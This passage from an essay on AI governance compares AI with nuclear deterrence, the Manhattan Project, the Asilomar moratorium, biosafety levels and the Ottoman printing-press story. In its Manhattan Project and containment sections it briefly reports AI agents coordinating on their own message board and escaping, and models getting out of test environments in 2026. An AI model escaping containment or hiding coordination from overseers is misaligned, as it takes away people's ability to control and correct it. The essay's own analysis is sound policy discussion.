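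The comparison makes the malfunction scheme look more workable than it is. The filters detected the Soviet bomb after it had exploded, which was soon enough for deterrence because the United States could still threaten to retaliate if the Soviet Union used one. Sabotage has to happen before the rival builds superintelligence, so detecting it afterward, as the filters did with the bomb, would be too late.

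A country could instead watch for very large data centres, which are visible from space. But it would then be threatening buildings that also serve hospitals and businesses, and satellite images would not reveal a new training method.

#### Knowing where the line is

A missile launch is a fairly clear event, but according to the Modern War Institute essay, people will probably recognise superintelligence only gradually, perhaps some time after it has arrived. A country may therefore wait too long for certainty, or act on suspicion and attack an ordinary project.

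The second mistake becomes more likely the longer the scheme lasts. If a government had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Nuclear forces have had false alarms too, but an officer who doubted a warning could wait a few minutes to see whether any missiles landed. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would have no comparable way to find out that it didn't exist.

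An agreed limit would help with this. If both countries promised not to build clusters above a certain size, for example, each would know what the other might attack. But such a deal would need the kind of verification just described, so deterrence would support a treaty rather than replace one.

#### Surviving retaliation

Assured destruction requires each side to have weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. Advanced AI might weaken this kind of deterrence by making submarines easier to find. According to the Modern War Institute essay, AI could help the hiding side just as much by producing decoys and false signals, so any advantage would probably be brief and hard to assess.

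Sabotage raises a different problem, because the country that carries it out is attacking first. The victim of a nuclear attack has little left to lose by striking back, but a country that bombs a rival's data centres in peacetime still has a great deal to lose, and the rival can threaten to punish it. Hatz describes a proposal by Baum and colleagues (2022), who suggest that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. They use Cold War deterrence to protect data centres, whereas the malfunction scheme uses it to make them targets. If the threats they describe were fully credible, the malfunction scheme would fail.

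These differences undercut the claim that deterrence by sabotage would be as stable as the Cold War, which was itself less stable than people tend to remember. They do not refute the weaker claim that fear of sabotage could make a government hesitate. Defenders of the stronger claim would need evidence about how well states can watch and disrupt each other's AI projects, and the history of missiles provides very little of it.

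### Is there another round?

Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* uses game theory to explain why the Cold War became stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people would both do better by cooperating, but each is tempted to betray the other. If they play repeatedly, they can learn to cooperate, because a player who betrays the other can be punished in a later round. Kluth thinks the AI race is more like chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling described a similar danger with two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither would light a match on purpose, but an accident could kill them both.

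The difference between these games matters because repeated play helps only if the players expect another round. American and Soviet leaders usually could. If a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will win for good, it has no later punishment to fear. If AI gives only a modest and temporary advantage, as Horowitz and Kahn expect, there will be many more rounds and the Cold War is a better guide, but the people who can take the most reassurance from this are those who were already the least worried.

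The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues more broadly, in *Against historic normalization*, that people choose historical analogies with comforting endings, such as the nuclear arms race, which people managed to control. This is a fair criticism of someone who cites the Cold War to show that rivalry over AI will probably end well. It doesn't apply to Amodei, whose comparison with North Korea wasn't meant to be comforting.

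### Is AI a new Manhattan Project?

American officials have also used nuclear history to argue for an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Rebecca Gibbons criticises this framing in War on the Rocks, but first draws two lessons from the nuclear comparison, about command and safe custody.

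Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful when it comes to command, because it draws attention to how much one person can decide. Polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limits on using them first. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch. People have begun to have similar worries about AI companies. A former colleague of Sam Altman's said Altman was not the person "who should have his finger on the button".

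The comparison breaks down because a president faces more safeguards than an AI executive. Voters can remove a president, Congress can impeach one, and officers can refuse an illegal launch order, while Gibbons finds few consequences for an AI executive who makes a reckless decision. If people want a check on a president, they have at least as much reason to want one on an unelected executive.

The US military uses the word "surety" to mean that its weapons are safe, secure and under control. Gibbons argues that AI models should get the same treatment if they are as dangerous as some experts believe, but doubts that this is possible. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the company had given tens of thousands of AI agents a task that its designers thought was impossible. The agents set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before they escaped. Because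 warheads can't try to escape, the methods that keep them safe may be necessary for AI but not sufficient.

The racing part of the precedent is even weaker, because the race with Germany was largely imaginary. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter by the physicist Leo Szilard warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In June 1942, before the Americans had produced their first chain reaction, Hitler decided against a bomb programme for practical reasons. Einstein later called signing the letter his biggest regret.

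The Manhattan Project shows that a government can build a new weapon quickly, but it isn't evidence that countries win such races by starting a crash programme, because the main rival had dropped out. It also shows that a government can keep racing against an opponent who has stopped, at least when it can't see what the opponent is doing.

Someone who favours an AI race can point out that, unlike in the Manhattan Project, Americans know they have a competitor and roughly how good it is, because Chinese companies release their models. This answers the worry about racing against nobody. But having such a close competitor also makes the Manhattan Project less attractive as a model. That project gave the United States a four-year monopoly, and a country whose rival is only months behind has little reason to expect the same.

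## What do the biological precedents show?

People who want AI developers to slow down often cite a precedent from biology. In July 1974 a committee of leading molecular biologists wrote a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Everyone seems to have complied. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) calls the letter a first in the history of science, and treats the 2023 letter asking AI developers to pause as the second.

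Biology has also given AI governance a way of grading precautions, and a treaty that one of its sponsors secretly broke.

### How the biologists stopped

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer to DNA from E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The lab planned to put the combined DNA into E. coli. The scientist Robert Pollack called Berg to warn him how dangerous this was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and then dropped the experiment. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Researchers could now do a huge range of experiments that nobody knew how to assess, so Berg's committee called for the moratorium.

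In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments would need stricter physical containment and weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued guidelines based on these rules and made them a condition of its grants.

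In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) asked how closely these events resembled work on AI safety. Grace started with six reasons to think such work would fail. The danger was unfamiliar, hard to reason about and at least fifteen years away. Few eminent scientists were worried, most of the remedies would be useless if the danger proved unreal, and nobody could safely learn by trial and error. If an earlier effort had succeeded despite these handicaps, that would show they do not guarantee failure.

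Asilomar shared four of the six to some degree. But eminent scientists led it (three of the five organisers won Nobel Prizes), and they were dealing with experiments that were ready to run. Both differences from AI have shrunk since 2015. Many leading AI researchers have publicly warned about the technology, and developers now worry about the models they are training as well as ones they might train in fifteen years. By Grace's criteria, Asilomar matches AI more closely now than when she wrote.

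### Do the differences from AI matter?

Biologists paused promising research for about seven months, so nothing about AI can refute the claim that scientists are able to do this. But people usually cite Asilomar to show that AI developers would pause if asked, or that they can write their own safety rules and keep them.

The usual objection is that AI research is more commercial than genetics research was in the 1970s. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* reports Berg's point that most researchers then worked in public institutions, whereas most AI scientists work for companies. Boyer and Stanley Cohen did apply for a patent in 1974, but nobody had a product to sell. Berg also thinks the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban when Congress later considered banning the research. This suggests that AI companies would be much less willing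 to pause than those researchers were.

Commercial pressure is weaker evidence about whether companies would follow safety rules. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, and many people expected companies to ignore them. Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more strictly than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety. Commercial pressure therefore counts against the first claim but not necessarily against the second. For AI, how much it counts against the second depends partly on whether a company would have to pay for the harm its models cause.

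The NIH could cut off funding to a biologist who broke the guidelines, but no funding body has that power over the big AI companies. This difference matters to anyone who expects AI developers to obey similar guidelines. It hardly affects the claim about pausing, because researchers observed the moratorium even though nobody enforced it.

The size of the field is less clear-cut. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that only a handful of laboratories could do the work in 1975, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that this made agreement easier. Yet Berg recalled that the new methods were simple enough for a high-school class. Vermeer recommends the genetic-engineering model for AI that is dangerous but easy to get, and recombinant DNA resembled such AI in being accessible. The most powerful AI is harder to build and only a few companies can build it, so the number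 of developers may not be the main obstacle to agreement. A biologist who paused risked falling a few months behind in publishing, whereas an AI company that pauses may lose its customers, and its government may fear losing ground to a rival state.

#### What containment made possible

Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, examined a different attempt to reuse Asilomar. In 2015 scientists proposed a temporary ban on using CRISPR, a precise tool for editing genes, to make changes that a baby would inherit. Guttinger argues that Asilomar depended on researchers first containing the hazard and then using the safe space this created to find out how dangerous it was. Airlines similarly banned phones and laptops during take-off and landing, engineers tested the devices on planes without passengers, and regulators then relaxed the ban.

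The first step works for edited embryos, because doctors can choose not to implant them. The second works only in part. Researchers can check an embryo in a dish to see whether the tool cut the right piece of DNA, but to learn how the change affects a person over a lifetime, they would have to let the embryo become a person. Mouse studies could help, but Guttinger thinks the final test would still have to be on people.

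Both steps are harder with AI. Developers can test a model on computers cut off from the Internet, but several companies' models got out of such test environments in 2026. A closed test can show whether a model is able to write malicious code. But even if no model escaped, the test couldn't easily show what happens when millions of people use the model for a year and connect it to other software, because that happens only after release. This difference weakens the claim that a pause would let scientists settle whether AI is safe, though a pause would still give them time to learn something.

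#### The attempt to repeat it

The 2023 letter is more direct evidence about AI than Asilomar is. It asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and the leading companies carried on. One failure doesn't prove that every such call will fail. Berg and his co-signers called for a halt to experiments they wanted to do themselves, whereas most signers of the AI letter did not run the leading laboratories. An appeal from the heads of those laboratories would be closer to the precedent.

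A voluntary research moratorium would still be unusual. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two cases in which scientists called for a moratorium on their own research until they could meet to sort out the issues, with several other contenders. Scientists also attempted a similar process for stem cells, apparently without success. These cases offer very little support for the claim that researchers usually stop when a technology looks dangerous.

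### Was Asilomar a success?

Recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, so nobody can tell how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and better safety procedures that halve the rate. The procedures halve the harm if each escape causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation. Rules like Asilomar's might therefore be good at reducing recoverable AI accidents but nearly useless against an unrecoverable one.

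The scientists' judgment also seems to have been biased. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer all noticed that researchers thought their own experiments were safe but had doubts about other people's. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. If AI companies share this bias, as seems likely, this part of the precedent is a reason for outside checks.

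The biologists were also under pressure, because many feared that the government would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last evening of the conference, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. The talk frightened people and, in Grace's account, encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. This pressure was part of what made Asilomar work, and citing Asilomar as a reason to leave AI companies alone amounts to proposing that it be removed.

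Some historians and social scientists make a more basic complaint, that scientists settled questions that belonged to everyone. Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut point out in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Asilomar's organisers excluded ethics and biological weapons from the agenda, and that the meeting did not consider deliberately releasing modified organisms. Senator Edward Kennedy said the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." When companies began to sell genetically modified crops, many farmers and consumers resisted. The three scholars see the long fight that followed as a return to the questions Asilomar had left out.

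In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy adds that poorer countries saw the issues differently. Some of their governments contested patents on modified crops, and some banned certain biotechnologies, but Western scientists dismissed their reasons. Parthasarathy made a related point at a 2025 session about who takes part in discussions of AI, arguing that relying on technical experts alone leaves people feeling that they have no say in policies that affect them (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*, 2025). Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) concludes that self-regulation may protect scientists' freedom for a while but has ultimately produced "reactive distrust".

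These critics dispute Berg's claim that Asilomar earned lasting public trust, but they don't dispute that the moratorium held. They are clearly right that the agenda was narrow. Berg and another organiser, David Baltimore, agree, and think the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions.

The critics' account of the consequences is less convincing. Genetically engineered insulin came from the same science, under the same rules, and never met the kind of resistance that engineered crops did. Jasanoff and colleagues accept that the medical uses won more political support. The narrow agenda of 1975 therefore can't fully explain why people rejected the crops, and nobody knows whether a broader agenda would have prevented the dispute.

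Even on the organisers' view, Asilomar has limited use as a precedent for AI. Researchers could perhaps meet and agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. If Berg and Baltimore are right, the same kind of meeting would be a poor way to decide how much work AI should take over from people, because that is not a scientific question.

### Did nanotechnology go the way of modified crops?

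People drew lessons from the fight over genetically modified crops long before AI became the main concern. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin warned a committee of the US Congress that nanotechnology, which engineers materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, could lose public support as those crops had. Others described this loss of support as going from "wow" to "yuck". The comparison became a standard argument for studying the ethics of nanotechnology early.

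By 2006, critics had found faults in both halves of the comparison. *nanophobia-phobia* (2006) reports that Arie Rip, who studies how technologies develop, pointed out that people had criticised genetic engineering from the beginning, so it never had a "wow" stage to fall from. Under the argument-from-example test, this makes the example false. Rip also thought that much of the talk about public fear came from people inside nanotechnology, who were afraid of the public.

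Other critics thought the comparison exaggerated the chance of a backlash. People eat food every day, give it to their children and often want it to be natural. Few feel the same way about computer chips or the coating on a pair of trousers. Feelings about food helped produce the opposition to genetically modified crops, so this difference is relevant and weakens the forecast of a backlash for most uses of nanotechnology.

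These critics also disliked what the comparison implied about public consultation. If the purpose of consultation is to prevent a backlash, a company that expects no protests has no reason to consult anyone. But people may deserve a say in a technology that affects them, as a matter of fairness, even if they are unlikely to protest.

The critics' forecast has held up well. Nanotechnology has met no opposition on the scale of the fight over crops, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Nanotechnology and GMO Link Repeated Again* says the public keeps dismissing it as a source of concern, however often journalists raise the idea. The critics may still have been wrong about the reason. The crop precedent helped persuade governments to fund research on the social and ethical side of nanotechnology, and that work may have prevented some opposition, making the original warning look mistaken. But most of the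 public heard little about that research, so the difference between food and other products seems the better explanation.

### Can AI have biosafety levels?

In February 2025 more than 300 people, including social scientists, regulators and artists, gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting, over twice as many as attended the original. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember 1975 as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of research, or as an elitist attempt to avoid regulation. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that participants published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those attending. Nobody tried to produce a single agreed statement this time.

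The discussions of AI were mostly about its use in biology. The entreaty *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* warns that this use could increase the risk of accidents and help people develop weapons. One example was Evo 2, a model trained on the genomes of many organisms. Its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but within a month of its publication, a user had added the missing data and posted the result online. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s also proved hardier than scientists had believed, but an outsider could not have restored their full strength and distributed copies to everyone.

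The same appeal suggests tiers of access to AI models, inspired by biosafety levels, but says these tiers would not be enough on their own. Biosafety levels grew out of the rules from Asilomar, and laboratories around the world use them to match their precautions to the danger of what they handle. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to AI in general in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the biological ones.

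| Level | Typical organism at this biosafety level | AI Safety Level in the 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless laboratory strain of E. coli | A system with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Salmonella | A model with early signs of dangerous abilities, but little more help to an attacker than a search engine |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | A model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited extent |
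| 4 | Ebola virus | Anthropic had not yet defined this level |

Anthropic's RSP was the first framework of its kind from an AI company, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and regulations in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

#### Grading a hazard before anyone knows it

A laboratory that orders a sample of tuberculosis knows which biosafety level it needs because doctors have observed the disease for centuries. An AI developer has to train a model before testing what it can do, and people may find further abilities after its release. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed the third level of protection, so it applied that level as a precaution without having established that the model required it.

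This difference is real, but it doesn't distinguish AI from every biological case. The scientists at Asilomar didn't know what their new organisms would do either. They graded experiments by features they could identify in advance, and the 1976 guidelines did the same. Monkey DNA needed stricter containment than frog DNA, for instance, because a virus hidden in monkey DNA seemed more likely to infect people. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up.

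AI developers can do something similar by grading a model before training according to how much computing power it will use or how capable its predecessor was. But these guesses may err in the other direction. George Church, a geneticist whom Grace interviewed, noted that biologists already knew before Asilomar that mutant microbes tend to be weak. AI developers, by contrast, change their models to make them more capable. Methods also improve each year, so the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model. A grade based on last year's models could therefore be too low, and a developer might find out only after training.

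A biosafety laboratory succeeds if it keeps the organism inside. An AI company can use containment to stop thieves from copying a model, but it also wants to let the public use the model. Biosafety levels offer little guidance on the safeguards this requires, which must still work when many strangers are trying to get around them.

The principle of matching precautions to danger applies to AI because it depends only on telling more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The claim that fixed levels will work as well for AI as they do in biology has much weaker support.

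#### What became of the levels

AI Safety Levels were still central to Anthropic's policy in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It presents the AI Safety Level Standards as those measures.

Version 3.0 followed in February 2026 and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended to the whole industry. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* says the company admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. By July, the levels no longer had their own main section. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports with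 external review, and its contents page mentions the levels only in an appendix title.

This ambiguity is to be expected if the difference between known organisms and untested models matters. But competition may be a second reason. A university laboratory that uses the right biosafety level doesn't usually lose its funding to one that ignores the rules, because the funder imposes the same rules on both. Anthropic wrote its own levels and competes with companies that can choose looser ones. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. A law that applied the same levels to every developer would help if competition was the main problem, but not if ambiguity was.

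### A ban that one of its sponsors broke

The organisers of the 1975 meeting left biological weapons off the agenda. Berg remembered that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. According to Rice University, another reason was that people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with the problem.

The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes. The United States had given up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it, and then built a larger secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least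 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

People can use this history on either side of the argument about AI agreements, because it bears on several claims.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rival states can agree to ban the military use of a technology that also has great civilian value. Nearly every country has now joined. The convention bans a purpose instead of a list of equipment, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe in order to make a vaccine. AI's many good uses therefore don't rule out a treaty, which could forbid particular uses, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, and allow the rest.

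The convention is much weaker evidence that countries would sign such a treaty for the most powerful AI. Armies had found germs slow, unpredictable and liable to infect their own side, so countries lost fairly little by renouncing them. Few governments think of advanced AI that way.

A third claim is that countries comply with bans that nobody checks. Most members of the convention probably have complied, which may be enough when each violation does limited harm, but not when a single violator could endanger everyone. Suppose twenty countries could build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 97 per cent chance of keeping its promise not to, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty keep it is 0.97^20, or about 54 per cent.

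The low military value of germs makes the precedent more worrying. The Soviet Union cheated to get a weapon of doubtful use, so a government that expected AI to decide the balance of power would have a stronger motive to cheat. A defender of unverified AI agreements would need to identify something that offsets this motive, such as a greater chance of getting caught. That is more plausible for violations involving the size of a data centre than for those involving what its computers are doing. Germs also made it hard to tell permitted from banned uses, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb.

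Without inspections, even an honest country may not be believed. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had ended their own programme. Inspections might have shown them they were wrong, although a government that wanted the weapons anyway could have ignored the evidence. If the United States and China each promised to limit AI and neither could check the other, the same suspicion could give both an excuse to cheat.

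The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspections, so it isn't evidence that an AI treaty with inspections would succeed. Its members spent years negotiating a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said the system would not catch cheats and would put companies' confidential information at risk. AI companies already raise the objection about confidentiality, so negotiators who want inspections should expect to face it early.

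## What does the printing press show about restricting a new technology?

People who want limits on AI cite Asilomar and the arms treaties, while those who oppose limits often cite the printing press. At a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, said that the Middle East had "overregulated" the press by banning it for 200 years. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) reports the three reasons he gave for the ban, each of which has a parallel in debates about AI. Calligraphers feared for their jobs. Religious scholars feared that people would print fake versions of the Quran. And the sultan's advisers, who did not know what the press would do, suggested banning it and watching what happened to other societies.

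Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, told much the same story on a podcast in 2024 (Fridman, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that the press made people smarter and made the Enlightenment possible, although it also led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe. The Ottomans, by contrast, banned printing in Arabic, he said, partly to protect the calligraphers, an explanation he got from Al Olama.

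The argument has three steps:

1. The Ottoman sultans banned the press.
2. The ban made their empire fall behind Europe.
3. Restricting AI would therefore do similar damage to a country today.

Differences between a printing press and an AI model affect only the last step of the argument. The first two steps are claims about history, and both are doubtful.

### Did the sultans ban printing?

According to the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. The historian Kathryn Schwartz had seen many Ottoman decrees, but never this one, when she came across a passing reference to it. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) treats the ban as a rumour and traces its history.

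Ann Blair, who taught Schwartz, retraces Schwartz's search in her *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023). Writers on the subject mention four decrees, but Schwartz found evidence for only two, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered officials to stop harassing two Italian merchants who sold books printed in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In 1727 Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, to print books in Istanbul.

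The earliest known report of a ban comes from André Thevet, a French priest, who mentioned it without evidence in a 1584 chapter about Gutenberg. Thevet knew no Arabic, and he had once published a travel account written by another man, who sued him for it. His version was also odder than the modern one, because he said the sultans had forbidden Turks to use printed books at all.

According to Blair, the story spread because it was useful. Europeans liked it as a sign of Eastern inferiority, while nineteenth-century Ottoman historians used the late arrival of printing to argue that a modern society must limit the influence of religion. In the twentieth century, the historian Bernard Lewis lent it his authority. Al Olama was therefore not the first to use the story to argue for modernisation.

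Other evidence also counts against a general ban. Leber notes in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that Bayezid received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence in 1483, the year in which Thevet says he banned such books. Ten years later, two Jewish brothers from Spain, David and Samuel ibn Nachmias, opened a press in Constantinople. Their first book ended with a blessing for Bayezid, which they would have been unlikely to print if printing were a capital crime. Jewish printers in the empire published more than 460 titles in the sixteenth century. An Armenian press opened in 1567 and a Greek one in 1627. According to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, the Jesuits had the Greek press closed a year later because of a rivalry between Christians.

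### No decree, but perhaps a restriction

None of this shows that a Muslim could have opened a press and printed in Arabic script. The missing decree is also weak evidence that there was no ban. A Turkish scholar pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives contain no edicts from before 1553, so a ban from the 1480s could easily have been lost.

Several European travellers reported that Jews in Constantinople could not print in Turkish or Arabic. Leber suspects that the travellers were trying to explain why nobody printed in those languages. They also said that Jews there printed in Latin and Greek, but there is no sign that Jewish printers used any letters other than Hebrew until the later seventeenth century.

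*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) accepts that the decree is doubtful but argues that the Ottomans severely restricted printing in Arabic script. Part of its evidence is the wording of the 1727 permission, which promises that printing will be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. Pearse's blog post *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009) also concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

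The best early evidence that there was no legal ban comes from Count Marsigli, an Italian who knew the language and had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war. He wrote that nobody prohibited the Turks from printing their books, but that they chose not to because they did not want to deprive Istanbul's copyists of a living. He put the number of copyists at about 90,000 and said the Turks had given this reason to Christians and Jews who hoped to introduce printing. If Marsigli is right, Al Olama is wrong about the ban but partly right about the calligraphers.

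Other explanations require no restriction. Leber thinks that Muslim demand for printed books was low enough for imports to meet it. Printing in Arabic script was also expensive, because the letters join and change shape depending on their position. Languagehat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?* quotes the historian Anton Howes at length. Howes reports that a European typesetter worked from a case about 3 feet wide with about 150 compartments, while one of the first Arabic presses in the empire reportedly needed an 18-foot case with 900. Howes does find evidence of suppression, but nearly all of it concerns non-Muslim printers.

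Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, disputes the idea that religious scholars and calligraphers opposed the printing press. Three judges and the head of a dervish lodge supervised the proofreading of Müteferrika's books, religious scholars took over his press after his death, and calligraphers later helped make printed books attractive to readers used to manuscripts. This is good evidence about the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but we can infer little from it about how such people felt in 1515.

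The claim that sultans banned the press for 200 years therefore has very little support. A looser claim, that Ottoman authorities discouraged or blocked printing in Arabic script, is plausible but disputed. Walton's question of whether the example is true is enough to reject Al Olama's version without comparing the press to AI.

### Why would a ruler refuse a useful machine?

If the looser claim is correct, its implications for AI depend on why the Ottomans restricted printing. Coşgel and colleagues give a different reason than Al Olama does.

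In their model, a ruler's income is the wealth society produces multiplied by the share he collects in tax. He can collect a larger share when people think he has a right to rule. In the Ottoman Empire, religious scholars helped persuade people that he did, and these scholars had authority because they controlled how knowledge passed from teacher to student. Printing would have made society richer but the scholars less influential.

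Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sultan collects 20 per cent of a surplus of 100, or 20. Printing would raise the surplus to 120, but it would also weaken the scholars, so that he could collect only 15 per cent. His income would fall to 18. He gains from the press only if his share stays above 20/120, or about 16.7 per cent. Below that, he does better by keeping the press out, even though his subjects lose.

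The model also explains why the Ottomans adopted firearms quickly: guns strengthened the army, which helped the sultan collect taxes. European rulers depended less on religious approval by the time Gutenberg's press appeared, so they had less to fear from it. By the eighteenth century the sultan could rely more on local notables and less on religious scholars, and he let Müteferrika print.

LeCun cited this paper in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence, the Printing Press, and the Ottomans*, an article about his use of the example. But the paper supports a narrower lesson than the one he drew. It describes a ruler who blocks a technology to protect his own power at his subjects' expense. That description would fit quite well if a government restricted AI because chatbots helped its critics organise, but not if it made developers check whether their models could help someone build a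 weapon, unless the check was a pretext.

### Did keeping out the press cause the decline?

Even a real ban might have done little harm. Selim conquered Egypt in 1517, two years after he is said to have renewed the ban, and the empire's weakness did not become obvious to the Ottomans until the late eighteenth century. The article on LeCun compares tracing that weakness to the ban with tracing an illness to food. If someone eats bad chicken and is sick the next day, the chicken is probably to blame, but nobody can trace diabetes to one chocolate bar eaten years before.

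The period after 1727 provides a rough test. If the lack of permission had been the main obstacle, printing should have spread quickly once Müteferrika received permission. Between 1729 and 1742 he printed 12,500 copies of 17 works, and about 3,000 copies were still unsold when he died. His successors reprinted one dictionary and then gave up. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century.

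This suggests that demand was the problem, but the test is imperfect. The sultan's permission excluded the Quran and other religious books, which may well have been what most buyers wanted. People who have never had cheap books also have less reason to learn to read, so the long delay could itself have caused the low demand in 1727.

The best evidence that late printing did lasting harm comes from comparing parts of Europe that the Ottomans ruled for different lengths of time. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* reports that longer Ottoman rule was associated with fewer print shops, less education and lower incomes today. In Romania, which the Ottomans and the Habsburgs had divided, illiteracy was about 20 percentage points higher on the Ottoman side in some of the earliest censuses. The paper attributes these differences partly to the late adoption of printing, but it describes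 the press as necessary rather than sufficient for mass literacy and also cites the empire's low spending on schools.

But Romanians did not write in Arabic script, so a ban on Arabic type would not have stopped anyone from printing books for them. The gap in Romania is therefore evidence about Ottoman government in general, and hardly any about the ban.

If LeCun is right that the ban was both real and ruinous, it shows that a country can seriously harm itself by keeping out a very useful technology for two centuries. It does not show that restrictions usually do such harm, and it is even weaker evidence about short or partial ones. Someone could accept all of Al Olama's history and still want a six-month pause or a compulsory safety test. Al Olama himself does not oppose all regulation. In the same speech, he called for training officials to regulate well and for helping workers whose jobs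 AI disrupts.

LeCun also compares AI to the printing press without mentioning the Ottomans. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes a speech at the United Nations in which he compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the press in the fifteenth century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". The obvious difference is that a pamphlet could start a riot but could not help its reader make a new virus. LeCun's answer is that people greatly overstate such dangers. He may be right, but his argument then depends on that judgment rather than on the comparison. The comparison adds little for someone who already accepts the judgment, and it is unlikely to persuade someone who rejects it, because they will think it leaves out the danger that worries them.

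### Has alarm about new technology always been wrong?

In the early 1470s, Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the Venetian island of Murano, begged the Doge to act against printers. He complained that they sold indecent books so cheaply that even young girls were reading Ovid. The printers were also ruining scribes like him. The Doge ignored him. In June 2026, Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* used de Strata to introduce a long line of similar complaints, from Plato's worries about writing to fears in the 1930s that radio would keep children indoors.

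People conclude from such lists that the alarm was misplaced or that resistance was futile, and they can easily move from one conclusion to the other.

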